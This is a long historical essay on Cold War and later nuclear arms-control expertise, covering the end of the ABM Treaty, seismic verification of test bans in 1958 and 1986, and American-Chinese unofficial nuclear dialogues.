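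The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the two governments agreed on one limit for partly different reasons and the American theory gave them a common way to describe it. They wrote in the treaty's preamble that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Rani argues that such statements were useful even if one side did not mean them, because each government became less uncertain about what the other wanted. This is partly right. Officials could appeal to the preamble in later disputes, and a government that had signed it would find it more awkward to start building a large defence. But neither side could have learned much from such easily made statements about what the other would do once the technology improved.

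### The end of the treaty

If both governments had believed the theory, the treaty would probably survive changes in their relative strength, since each would think its own large defences harmful whatever its position. If they had signed for separate reasons, the treaty would be at risk whenever one side's reasons no longer applied.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, longer than the unusual mood in Congress that had produced it. Reagan announced his plan for a new missile defence in 1983, and two years later his administration claimed that the treaty permitted tests of exotic technologies. Senators who had studied the negotiating record disputed this, and the administration kept its programme within the older interpretation. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and its foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar had broken the treaty. Neither government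 withdrew over these disputes. By then, the treaty had defenders in both capitals who had played no part in the original bargain.

After the Cold War, Moscow became more committed to the treaty than Washington, though the idea behind it had once sounded to a Soviet delegate like a translation error. In July 1992 a Russian official called the treaty a "bulwark of strategic stability". The Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* quoted the phrase while arguing for the treaty's abolition. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* still describes the treaty as an attempt to remove one of the powerful drivers of the arms race.

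Some Russians had no doubt come to believe the theory, but it also now served Russia's interests very well, because Russia was much poorer than the United States and could not have matched a large American defence. Vladimir Putin inherited the dispute over the ABM Treaty when he took office. As *Who is in Charge?* (2002) recounts, he quickly got parliament to ratify START II, another agreement to cut offensive weapons, in April 2000. Parliament made clear that Russia could leave START II if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

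George W. Bush gave notice of American withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He said that the Cold War was over and that the United States needed to defend itself against terrorists and against hostile states that had a few missiles. The withdrawal shows that Washington no longer saw the theory as enough reason to keep the limit. It does not show that Washington had rejected the whole theory, because an American official could accept Bush's argument and still think that a large defence against Russia would be dangerous. The bargaining reasons had also gone, because Congress was now willing to pay for defences and the United States no longer needed a treaty to restrain a Soviet system.

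Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, but otherwise it did little at first. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences, as a response to the American decision. The arms controllers would have expected such a response, though Russia may have had other reasons to build the weapons and Putin had an incentive to blame Washington.

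## Scientists and the verification of a test ban, 1958 and 1986

A ban on nuclear tests depended on whether one country could detect another's secret explosions. Scientists could investigate this by experiment, unlike the question of whether missile defences would tempt a frightened government to strike first. Explosions in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and thousands of earthquakes happen every year. American and Soviet scientists tried to settle the detection question together in 1958 and again in 1986.

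### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Campaigners wanted to stop nuclear tests mainly because of radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. By 1957 both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but Washington wanted to agree on controls before signing, and Moscow feared that inspectors would be spies.

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts work out how to detect nuclear tests. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), Soviet officials thought the experts would settle the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, while the Americans wanted to know whether a treaty was feasible.

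The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They were government delegates, and both governments describe them as experts of the two sides in the letters that accompany the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). The Western team came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the three American delegates as politically balanced. The chairman, James Fisk, was neutral on a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one and Ernest Lawrence opposed it. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat.

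The experts knew of one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave should push the ground up at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first movement should be up in some places and down in others. The experts agreed that they needed a clear reading of this first movement from at least five stations.

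The number of stations therefore depended on how small an explosion they wanted to identify. Herbert Scoville, a CIA official, described the bargaining in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account he wrote for the agency. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Proposal | Control posts | Smallest explosion it was meant to identify reliably |
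|---|---|---|
| First Western design | about 650 | 1 kiloton |
| First Soviet design | 100 | 1 kiloton |
| Second Soviet design | 130 | 5 kilotons |
| Agreed network | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 5 kilotons |

The experts expected the agreed network to identify at least 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 events of that size a year that might have been explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The network would also detect underground explosions of 1 kiloton, but it could distinguish only a few of them from earthquakes. The two sides disagreed on who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

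Some of the agreement came from evidence. Early on, the Soviet scientists used theory to estimate how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion. Three Westerners worked overnight through more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the actual distances were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their conclusions with minor changes. Scoville thought politics explained other Soviet concessions, such as accepting 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff.

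Before the conference, many in the American delegation suspected that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. But the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network sensitive enough to detect a 1-kiloton explosion, which would have made cheating harder. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had dropped the suspicion.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958) announced in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that supervising a ban was technically possible. He said the Soviet experts' agreement made this conclusion even more important, and he proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October. The Surprise Attack Conference later that year produced no such agreement.

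### New data

The experts had based their estimates for underground tests on a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. Fisk told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

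The new data showed that a ban would be harder to verify. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the agreed network could reach its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts in Geneva had put the number at 20 to 100.

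Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. In November 1959 they sent scientists, again under Fedorov, to a second round of technical talks, which went badly. The Soviet scientists complained that the American seismographs were not the kind specified in 1958, and the Americans replied that no existing instrument, Soviet ones included, met that specification. The two delegations also disagreed about which readings to leave out, and so arrived at different formulas for how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground.

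In the formulas below, M is seismic magnitude, Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons, and the logarithms are to base 10. Barth gives the first two formulas, and Richards and Zavales give the later ones.

| Formula | Magnitude of 1 kiloton | Magnitude of 5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| Soviet, 1959: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 | 4.67 |
| For the Nevada site, published 1981: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.49 |
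| For the Kazakhstan site, published 1992: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 4.97 |

Small differences in magnitude mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a weaker signal is harder to tell apart from the many earthquakes of similar strength. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

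The later measurements for Nevada fall about halfway between the two formulas of 1959. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, even the optimistic Soviet formula gave magnitudes that were too low. The comparison is rough, because seismologists in 1959 used several magnitude scales, but it suggests that the Americans greatly overestimated the difficulty of monitoring the place that mattered most to them. By the early 1970s it was clear that practically all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be distinguished from a 5-kiloton explosion. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 a year could not be.

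The Americans did get a hint of this. In March 1960 Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the blast had shaken the ground as strongly as a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, said he did not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right.

### The big hole

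Latter had meanwhile found a possible way to cheat. When a bomb explodes in tightly packed rock, it crushes the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If it explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a 1-kiloton one.

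American and British experts concluded in the US State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* that the "large hole" required re-examining the Geneva system. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the theory, but the reduction was less than 300-fold.

Latter and Bethe presented the idea together at the 1959 talks. Latter opposed a test ban, but Bethe was one of its best-known supporters, so he was defending a theory that hurt his own cause. Haas expected this kind of honesty from members of an epistemic community. But it did not impress Fedorov, who asked whether Latter had come to help end the tests or to prevent that. One Soviet scientist suggested that a cavity might even make the signal stronger. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory in principle but doubted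 that anyone could use it, whereas Barth says they rejected it as speculation.

Barth found that the scientists' final positions matched their nationalities completely, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. This is more worrying than if they had been lying, because the data were uncertain enough for competent and apparently sincere scientists on each side to read them in their own government's favour.

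### What was left for 1963

In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, and Khrushchev refused. In February 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 as well, which American experts thought meant about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. Neither government knew that the threshold would have allowed larger explosions in Nevada, where magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons, than at the main Soviet site, where it corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons.

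By 1962 a Soviet delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament was arguing that an international network was unnecessary because stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan had recorded an American underground test in New Mexico. The stations had recorded it, but people cannot always tell what caused a recorded tremor. That March, US officials still saw a need for international control of underground tests, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*.

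The argument narrowed to the number of inspections. By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered two or three a year on Soviet territory, and American negotiators were asking for seven. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. Governments could monitor such tests without entering one another's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

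Seismology was probably not the only reason for the gap. The US Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, opposed a full ban and would have opposed it even with perfect monitoring. But any treaty needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Christian Herter, who became Secretary of State in 1959, warned that the new findings on detection would make it very hard to get a full ban approved. The scientists' doubts gave opponents an argument that undecided senators could accept.

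The experts of 1958 helped start negotiations, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years while they talked. But the experts' agreement on underground tests broke down over new evidence that only one side had collected. Nobody built the Geneva network. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and with the network they could have monitored them about ten times better.

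### Velikhov's offer

The next serious attempt came from Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist with access to the country's leader. He ran fusion research and was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He had discussed arms control with senior American physicists at Pugwash and in talks between the two countries' academies. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev, then one of its younger members, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became Soviet leader the following March and Velikhov became a close adviser, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. All three men took part in these events, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

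Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, was chairman of the Federation of American Scientists and had been meeting Velikhov and his colleagues since 1983. In the interview *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), he says that the Americans had never heard of Gorbachev. He recalls of their Soviet colleagues, "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know".

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan declined. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. This was an extraordinary offer, given that Khrushchev had bargained over just a few inspections a year.

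Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. He presented it on 22 May 1986 at a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel had organised in Moscow, and the NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement six days later. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987) describes a plan for three jointly staffed stations around the Soviet site and three around the American one in Nevada. The NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks.

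*How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports that some members of the Politburo strongly opposed letting Americans in while no Soviet team could go to Nevada. The American seismologists reached Moscow on 4 July and set up their first station on 9 July. The Communist Party leadership formally endorsed the project in a CPSU Central Committee resolution also dated 9 July, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). Velikhov seems to have had enough support to bring the Americans in before that formal endorsement.

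The resolution puts Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. It also orders the party's propaganda department to promote the project through an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television interviews with the Americans. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*, that he strongly suspected the Soviet government had motives other than science, but thought the measurements were worth making anyway.

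### What the stations measured

The three stations stood about 200 kilometres from the test site, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. The teams began with portable instruments on the surface and later put seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there was less noise.

The stations did not record any Soviet nuclear tests. At first there were none to record, because of Gorbachev's moratorium. After testing resumed in February 1987, a military officer flew to each station before every explosion to have the instruments switched off and sealed. Getting people back to restart them took so long that the stations were out of action about half the time for the next two months.

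Cochran had a fair defense of the shutdowns. The stations were meant to detect unannounced tests, and the Soviet Union had to warn the Americans of each test in order to shut the stations down. Still, a host that can switch off the instruments controls what they record, so a real treaty would have had to forbid shutdowns.

The stations could measure how well seismic waves travel through the rock around the site. They recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American nuclear tests in Nevada. In September 1987 the two teams also set off three large chemical explosions near the stations. The waves of most interest were fast vibrations of 30 to 40 cycles a second, which help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes but often fade before they reach distant instruments. Three American seismologists had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could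 verify a ban on tests above 1 kiloton even if the other side used cavities. They had assumed that these fast vibrations travelled well and that quiet sites were available. Early results from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions.

The measurements also bore on an accusation of cheating. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded this. The estimates depended on the rock. By the later formulas, a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of

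4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 6.08.

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the same reading would solve 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y and get about 470 kilotons. American officials knew of the difference and corrected for it, but not enough, according to Cochran.

The new stations let scientists check the correction. Seismic waves lose as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. The US government knew the size of its own tests, so readings of those tests in Kazakhstan showed how much the rock there weakened the signal. Cochran said the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was campaigning for a ban, but American university seismologists had collected the data with Soviet colleagues, and other experts could examine it.

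### What the governments did next

The US government approved the export of the seismometers in little more than a week, but it would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the planned American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method the administration preferred. CORRTEX estimates the size of an explosion from the speed of its shock wave, measured with a cable near the bomb. It could help enforce the 150-kiloton limit but could not detect a secret test. American seismologists set up temporary stations in Nevada in February 1987, and Soviet colleagues were able to join them there in 1988.

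Congress was more enthusiastic. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House of Representatives the first seismogram from Kazakhstan, and the House voted to halt American tests above 1 kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. The Senate did not agree. Gorbachev gave up waiting and resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

Contact between the governments still grew. In 1988 each measured one of the other's nuclear tests in an official joint experiment, and in 1990 the 150-kiloton treaty finally came into force. In October 1992 George H. W. Bush signed a law that stopped American testing and required negotiations on a full ban. Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It has not entered into force, because nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so.

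The project's influence on this outcome is easier to trace in 1986 than in 1992. Markey used its results in the 1986 debate, and a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop worked with him on the measure. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and senators had much less reason to fear that Moscow would get ahead by cheating.

### Why the closed state moved first

The Soviet government approved the seismic stations within a week of Cochran's proposal, while American supporters of a test halt needed six years to get one through Congress. Political scientists, including Thomas Risse-Kappen in *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), have explained this contrast by the two countries' domestic structures. They argue that outsiders who want to change a government's policy need access to people in power and a coalition strong enough to win. As with the ABM Treaty, gaining access was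 the harder task in Moscow, and building a coalition was the harder one in Washington.

Matthew Evangelista reached a similar conclusion in *Unarmed Forces*. He credits scientists and activists from abroad with giving a closed society information and ideas, which at times encouraged Soviet leaders to choose moderate policies over hard-line ones. *The paradox of state strength*, which covers nuclear testing and missile defence, adds that as the Soviet political system opened up after 1989, advocates of disarmament could campaign more freely but had less effect, because Gorbachev's support counted for less once more people could obstruct him.

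The seismic project fits this argument well, but it also shows a weakness of closed systems. A policy that depends on one man's agreement can end when he changes his mind, as the Soviet halt to testing did in 1987. Velikhov also may not have needed to persuade Gorbachev to stop testing. Gorbachev did so five months after taking office, and there is no sign that he had ever opposed a test ban. Velikhov probably had more influence on the decision to let foreigners in, since that broke with a habit of secrecy and members of the Politburo resisted it.

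Risse-Kappen concedes that Gorbachev was looking for new ideas because the old policies had failed. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth go much further in an article published in the winter of 2000–01. They argue that Soviet economic decline explains most of the change in foreign policy. The economy had been slowing since the 1970s while the country supported an enormous military and subsidised its allies. The country was also largely cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer and more advanced. In their view, almost any Soviet leader would have had to retreat, and new ideas appealed to Gorbachev because the old policy had become too expensive. They note that even senior officers who disliked his concessions agreed that the country could not keep carrying this burden.

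Risse-Kappen had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced similar economic conditions, yet they left arms talks in 1983 and built nuclear weapons faster. China's leaders reformed their economy without relaxing political control. A materialist can reply that governments are slow to recognise decline, and that the two predecessors were old and ill, and together ruled for less than two and a half years.

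Brooks and Wohlforth better explain the largest concessions, such as the withdrawal of troops from Eastern Europe, because those saved a lot of money. Their theory does less to explain why Gorbachev halted testing, which saved little compared with the cost of the armed forces, or allowed the seismic stations, which saved nothing. Economic trouble gave him a reason to want better relations with Washington, but he could have pursued them without letting Americans live near a nuclear test site.

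A different self-interested explanation is more plausible here. A halt to testing by both countries would have hampered American work on new weapons, including an X-ray laser for missile defence powered by nuclear explosions. The Soviet government therefore had a reason to make a ban look practical, and the party's instructions to its propagandists show that it cared how the project looked. But the propaganda could succeed only if the Americans made real measurements, because they were free to go home and report that the stations were useless.

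### Agreeing and measuring

The 1958 report contained opinions that both delegations were willing to sign. The United States collected all of the better data that came later, using its own instruments to record its own explosions. Soviet scientists could question the seismographs and the choice of readings, but they had no readings of their own to offer. In 1960 the positions were reversed, and Latter dismissed a correct Soviet report because he could not check it.

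In Kazakhstan the two teams ran the same instruments and had the same recordings. Their first published account, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues), was a joint paper with six Soviet co-authors. The teams could still disagree about what a recording meant, but neither could accuse the other of inventing it or of using the wrong seismograph.

The project also gave Americans evidence, beyond the scientists' opinions, that the Soviet government would accept monitoring. Moscow let foreigners install sensitive equipment near a secret site, which was harder to fake than a promise from Velikhov. This made it hard to maintain the old American objection that Moscow would never allow real monitoring. It did not prove that the Soviet Union would never cheat, and the shutdowns during tests showed that the army still set limits.

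The measurements had less effect on people who opposed a ban for other reasons. Cochran describes Reagan as the only president who actively opposed a full ban. His administration wanted to keep testing, so proof that it could safely stop was of no use to it. Even supporters of a ban have to decide how large an undetected test they would tolerate, which Richards and Zavales note is a political judgement.

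The monitoring system for the 1996 treaty includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. The system has narrowed the old dispute over verification to very small explosions. Both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of carrying out small secret tests. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the administrations gave no evidence of Russian tests, and their seismic evidence of possible Chinese tests is ambiguous.

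## American and Chinese nuclear experts in unofficial talks

The United States and China have never negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons with each other, so their experts have had no equivalent of the ABM Treaty to work towards. Santoro (2022) writes in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the two countries have never had an arms-control relationship and that experts have done most of the talking. Those unofficial talks are the closest precedent for contact between American and Chinese AI researchers, since they concerned relations between the same two governments.

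### Panofsky in Beijing

In May 1988 Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford particle physicist, went to Beijing to check on a collider he was helping the Chinese government build. He also chaired CISAC, the US National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control, and hoped to start talks on nuclear weapons like those the committee already held with Soviet scientists. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, reconstructs the visit largely from Panofsky's diary.

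About 30 people came to hear Panofsky, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. His account of the ABM Treaty resembled Adler's. He said Paul Doty's group had helped persuade the Soviet side that offensive and defensive weapons were linked. He added that the treaty was especially good for China, whose small force could still deter as long as nobody built a large defence.

Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate and an old friend of Zhu's, arranged a lunch for the three of them, where Zhu promised to do his best to set up a Chinese counterpart to CISAC.

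Six Chinese specialists attended the first formal meeting that October, after Zhu obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. One of them, the weapons scientist Hu Side, recalled much later that they reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. The Americans therefore could not tell whether a Chinese colleague was speaking for himself. But a leader of the weapons programme could hear the Americans' arguments within hours, which no one at Pugwash could have counted on.

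The Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989 interrupted the meetings, which resumed in California in October 1991. That year the Chinese side formally established the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC), with Zhu as chairman. The National Academy of Sciences' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* dates the dialogue with China from 1988.

### Experts inside the state

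The Chinese scientists asked Panofsky early on where CISAC's money came from, and he said it came from private foundations. China had nothing similar, and every member of CSGAC worked for the government. The difference showed in the conversation, where Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine but no Chinese speaker openly questioned Chinese policy.

The institutes that designed China's nuclear weapons also produced many of its arms-control experts. *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (Li 2011) describes how these institutes began sending scientists to international meetings in the late 1980s. The scientists started with technical subjects such as verification, where they could argue with graphs and formulas, and moved on to policy as they gained confidence. Younger colleagues studied arms control at Princeton, MIT and Stanford, and at Sandia, an American weapons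 laboratory. Li himself once directed the arms-control division of a weapons institute and held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton.

Soviet scientists who wanted to limit missile defences had to find a way to reach their leaders, but Zhu and his colleagues already had access because they ran the programme that arms control would restrict. It is less clear whether people in that position could tell their government anything it did not want to hear.

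### Learning or adaptation

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, asked in 1996 whether China had learned from its contact with arms control or only adapted to it. A government that learns changes its mind about what makes it safe, while one that adapts changes only its behaviour, to avoid criticism or gain some advantage. Johnston found that adaptation better explained most of what China had done by then.

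China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 is a good test case because the treaty put China at a disadvantage. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban left China with far less test data.

Chinese weapons scientists once thought that test bans were a trick. In 1963 Zhu drafted a report for Premier Zhou Enlai titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". It argued that Washington and Moscow had already done the tests they needed in the atmosphere, could do the rest underground, and wanted to stop China from getting the bomb. In 1986 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, gave up atmospheric tests under foreign pressure, overruling the weapons programme's leaders. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that politics could end their work at short notice, and that a ban on all tests would probably come next.

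According to Wang, China's weapons scientists prepared for a test ban by persuading the government to speed up underground tests in 1986 and again in 1992, mainly to perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced within hours that it would stop testing. This suggests that one use of the talks with CISAC was to give the scientists early warning of a ban, so that they could finish testing before it arrived.

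There are also signs of learning in how much Zhu's views changed after he wrote the 1963 report. At the 1991 meeting he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. The next year he co-wrote a paper arguing that new weapons usually start a new round of the arms race, and that scientists could discourage leaders from building them by pointing out the countermeasures. Bethe and Garwin had made a similar argument about missile defence.

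It is less clear that he got these views from the Americans. The two sides agreed in 1991 that the only purpose of nuclear weapons should be to deter others from using them. That was already close to China's official policy of no first use, its promise since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The American government rejected such a promise, so on this point the American scientists had moved towards the Chinese position.

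Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, listed China's signature among the talks' achievements. Panofsky thought the talks had helped persuade China to give up its claim to a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for example for large engineering works. But the physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with Panofsky about these explosions and later turned against them, said that Panofsky had not convinced him and that he had worked out for himself that they would cause too much pollution.

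Reputation may better explain why China signed. Johnston argued in a later book that China accepted the ban largely to avoid being the country that wrecked a treaty most of the world wanted. If so, China could have signed without changing its beliefs about nuclear weapons. Its rush to test beforehand also fits this explanation, although it does not prove that the scientists were insincere. Eisenhower's science advisers, who included committed supporters of arms control, recommended a test ban in 1958 partly because it would preserve an American lead.

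The government seems mostly to have adapted, while some of its scientists probably learned. The scientists had a clear route to the leadership, but no one has shown that their arguments, rather than foreign opinion, led to the decision.

### The laboratories and the Cox Report

From 1996, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories went beyond talks and ran joint projects. In the best known, the Americans supplied sensors and computers for a demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material. As in Kazakhstan ten years earlier, scientists from two rival countries worked with the same equipment.

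The exchanges ended in 1998 or 1999 (accounts differ) amid accusations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published these accusations in the Cox Report. China's nuclear establishment would not resume the exchanges until the US government acknowledged their benefits, which it never did. Wang reports that in 2017 Congress refused to send a letter describing the past cooperation as legal and mutually beneficial.

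Li notes that Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting their American counterparts in other settings after the affair. But when Americans later proposed modest working-level cooperation to build trust that might spread upwards, the Chinese experts replied that trust had to start with the leaders. They said that cooperation without such trust could do harm, and cited the Cox Report as proof.

### A thousand definitions

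CISAC and CSGAC next tried to agree on the meanings of nuclear security terms. In November 2008 the American side presented the first Chinese–English glossary of these terms, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008). The glossary defined about 1,000 terms. National Academies (2008) lists Garwin and Johnston among the contributors.

Translating "deterrence" could cause misunderstanding. China's weapons scientists translated the word as *weishe*, which, according to Li, meant coercion to most of the Chinese military. An American who told a Chinese officer that both countries relied on deterrence might therefore have seemed to be accusing China of making threats.

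The glossary did not fix this, because the Second Artillery, which operated China's land-based missiles, never fully accepted it. *Making the U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (Li and Kulacki, 2011) summarises an event at which Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the people who wrote it had also failed to agree on some important concepts, such as how "limited" deterrence differs from "minimal" deterrence. Minimal deterrence generally means a small force that can only retaliate, whereas limited deterrence implies enough weapons to fight a small nuclear war. Americans therefore wanted to understand this distinction more than anything else about China's plans.

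Kulacki compared the two sides to the chickens and ducks in a Chinese saying, who talk without understanding each other. American analysts dismissed China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Chinese attributed this to arrogance. Kulacki thought a classified Chinese military textbook should have settled the matter, since it described a small force, kept off alert and used only to retaliate. The textbook is good evidence of what China planned in peacetime. But an American could understand the promise perfectly and still doubt that a government losing a war would keep it, and agreeing on definitions would not remove that doubt.

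The glossary had one traceable result. The National Academies say it led to an official glossary by the five recognised nuclear powers, presented in 2015. American and Chinese experts have since begun similar work on the vocabulary of cybersecurity and AI.

### The Track 1.5 dialogue

Alongside the scientists' talks, a larger dialogue that included serving officials and officers began in 2004. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects assessments of it by two American and two Chinese participants. The dialogue had met 22 times by 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on it, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Pacific Forum (2024), the research institute that organised much of the dialogue, confirms that nearly all the money came from that agency.

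The Beijing meetings grew from 29 people to more than 80. At first the Second Artillery sent observers, who sat in the back row, and it later allowed its teachers of strategy to join the discussion. Li thinks the Chinese side's preparatory meetings were useful in themselves because they made officers and civilian experts discuss nuclear strategy together.

The Americans learned things that were hard to find in published sources. In 2008, for example, Chinese participants disagreed in front of them about China's no-first-use policy and revealed that the country's leaders had reviewed whether to keep it. The leaders kept the policy and decided to respond to American advances by improving the quality of China's forces rather than greatly increasing their number, which would not fit the country's "peaceful rise".

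The American government hoped that the dialogue would lead to official talks, which China kept refusing. Roberts reports that China's experts, apparently unanimously, advised the Communist Party's leaders to accept an American invitation to discuss strategic stability, but the leaders rejected the advice. Some of the experts had given it because they wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and others because they wanted another opportunity to criticise American weapons. They agreed on a policy but did not share the beliefs that would make them an epistemic community.

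In 2018 China postponed the Beijing meeting after the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's weapons-buying department. The Pentagon agency withdrew its support in 2019, and the talks formally ended early in 2020. American officials had threatened to stop the unofficial talks if China kept treating them as a substitute for official ones, and felt they had to carry out the threat.

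### What they still disagreed about

Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had a reason to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons, while Chinese participants often used it to mean the general balance of military power. According to China-US Focus, Chinese military officials proposed talks in 2017 on a kind of stability that included politics, the economy and technology, but the United States declined.

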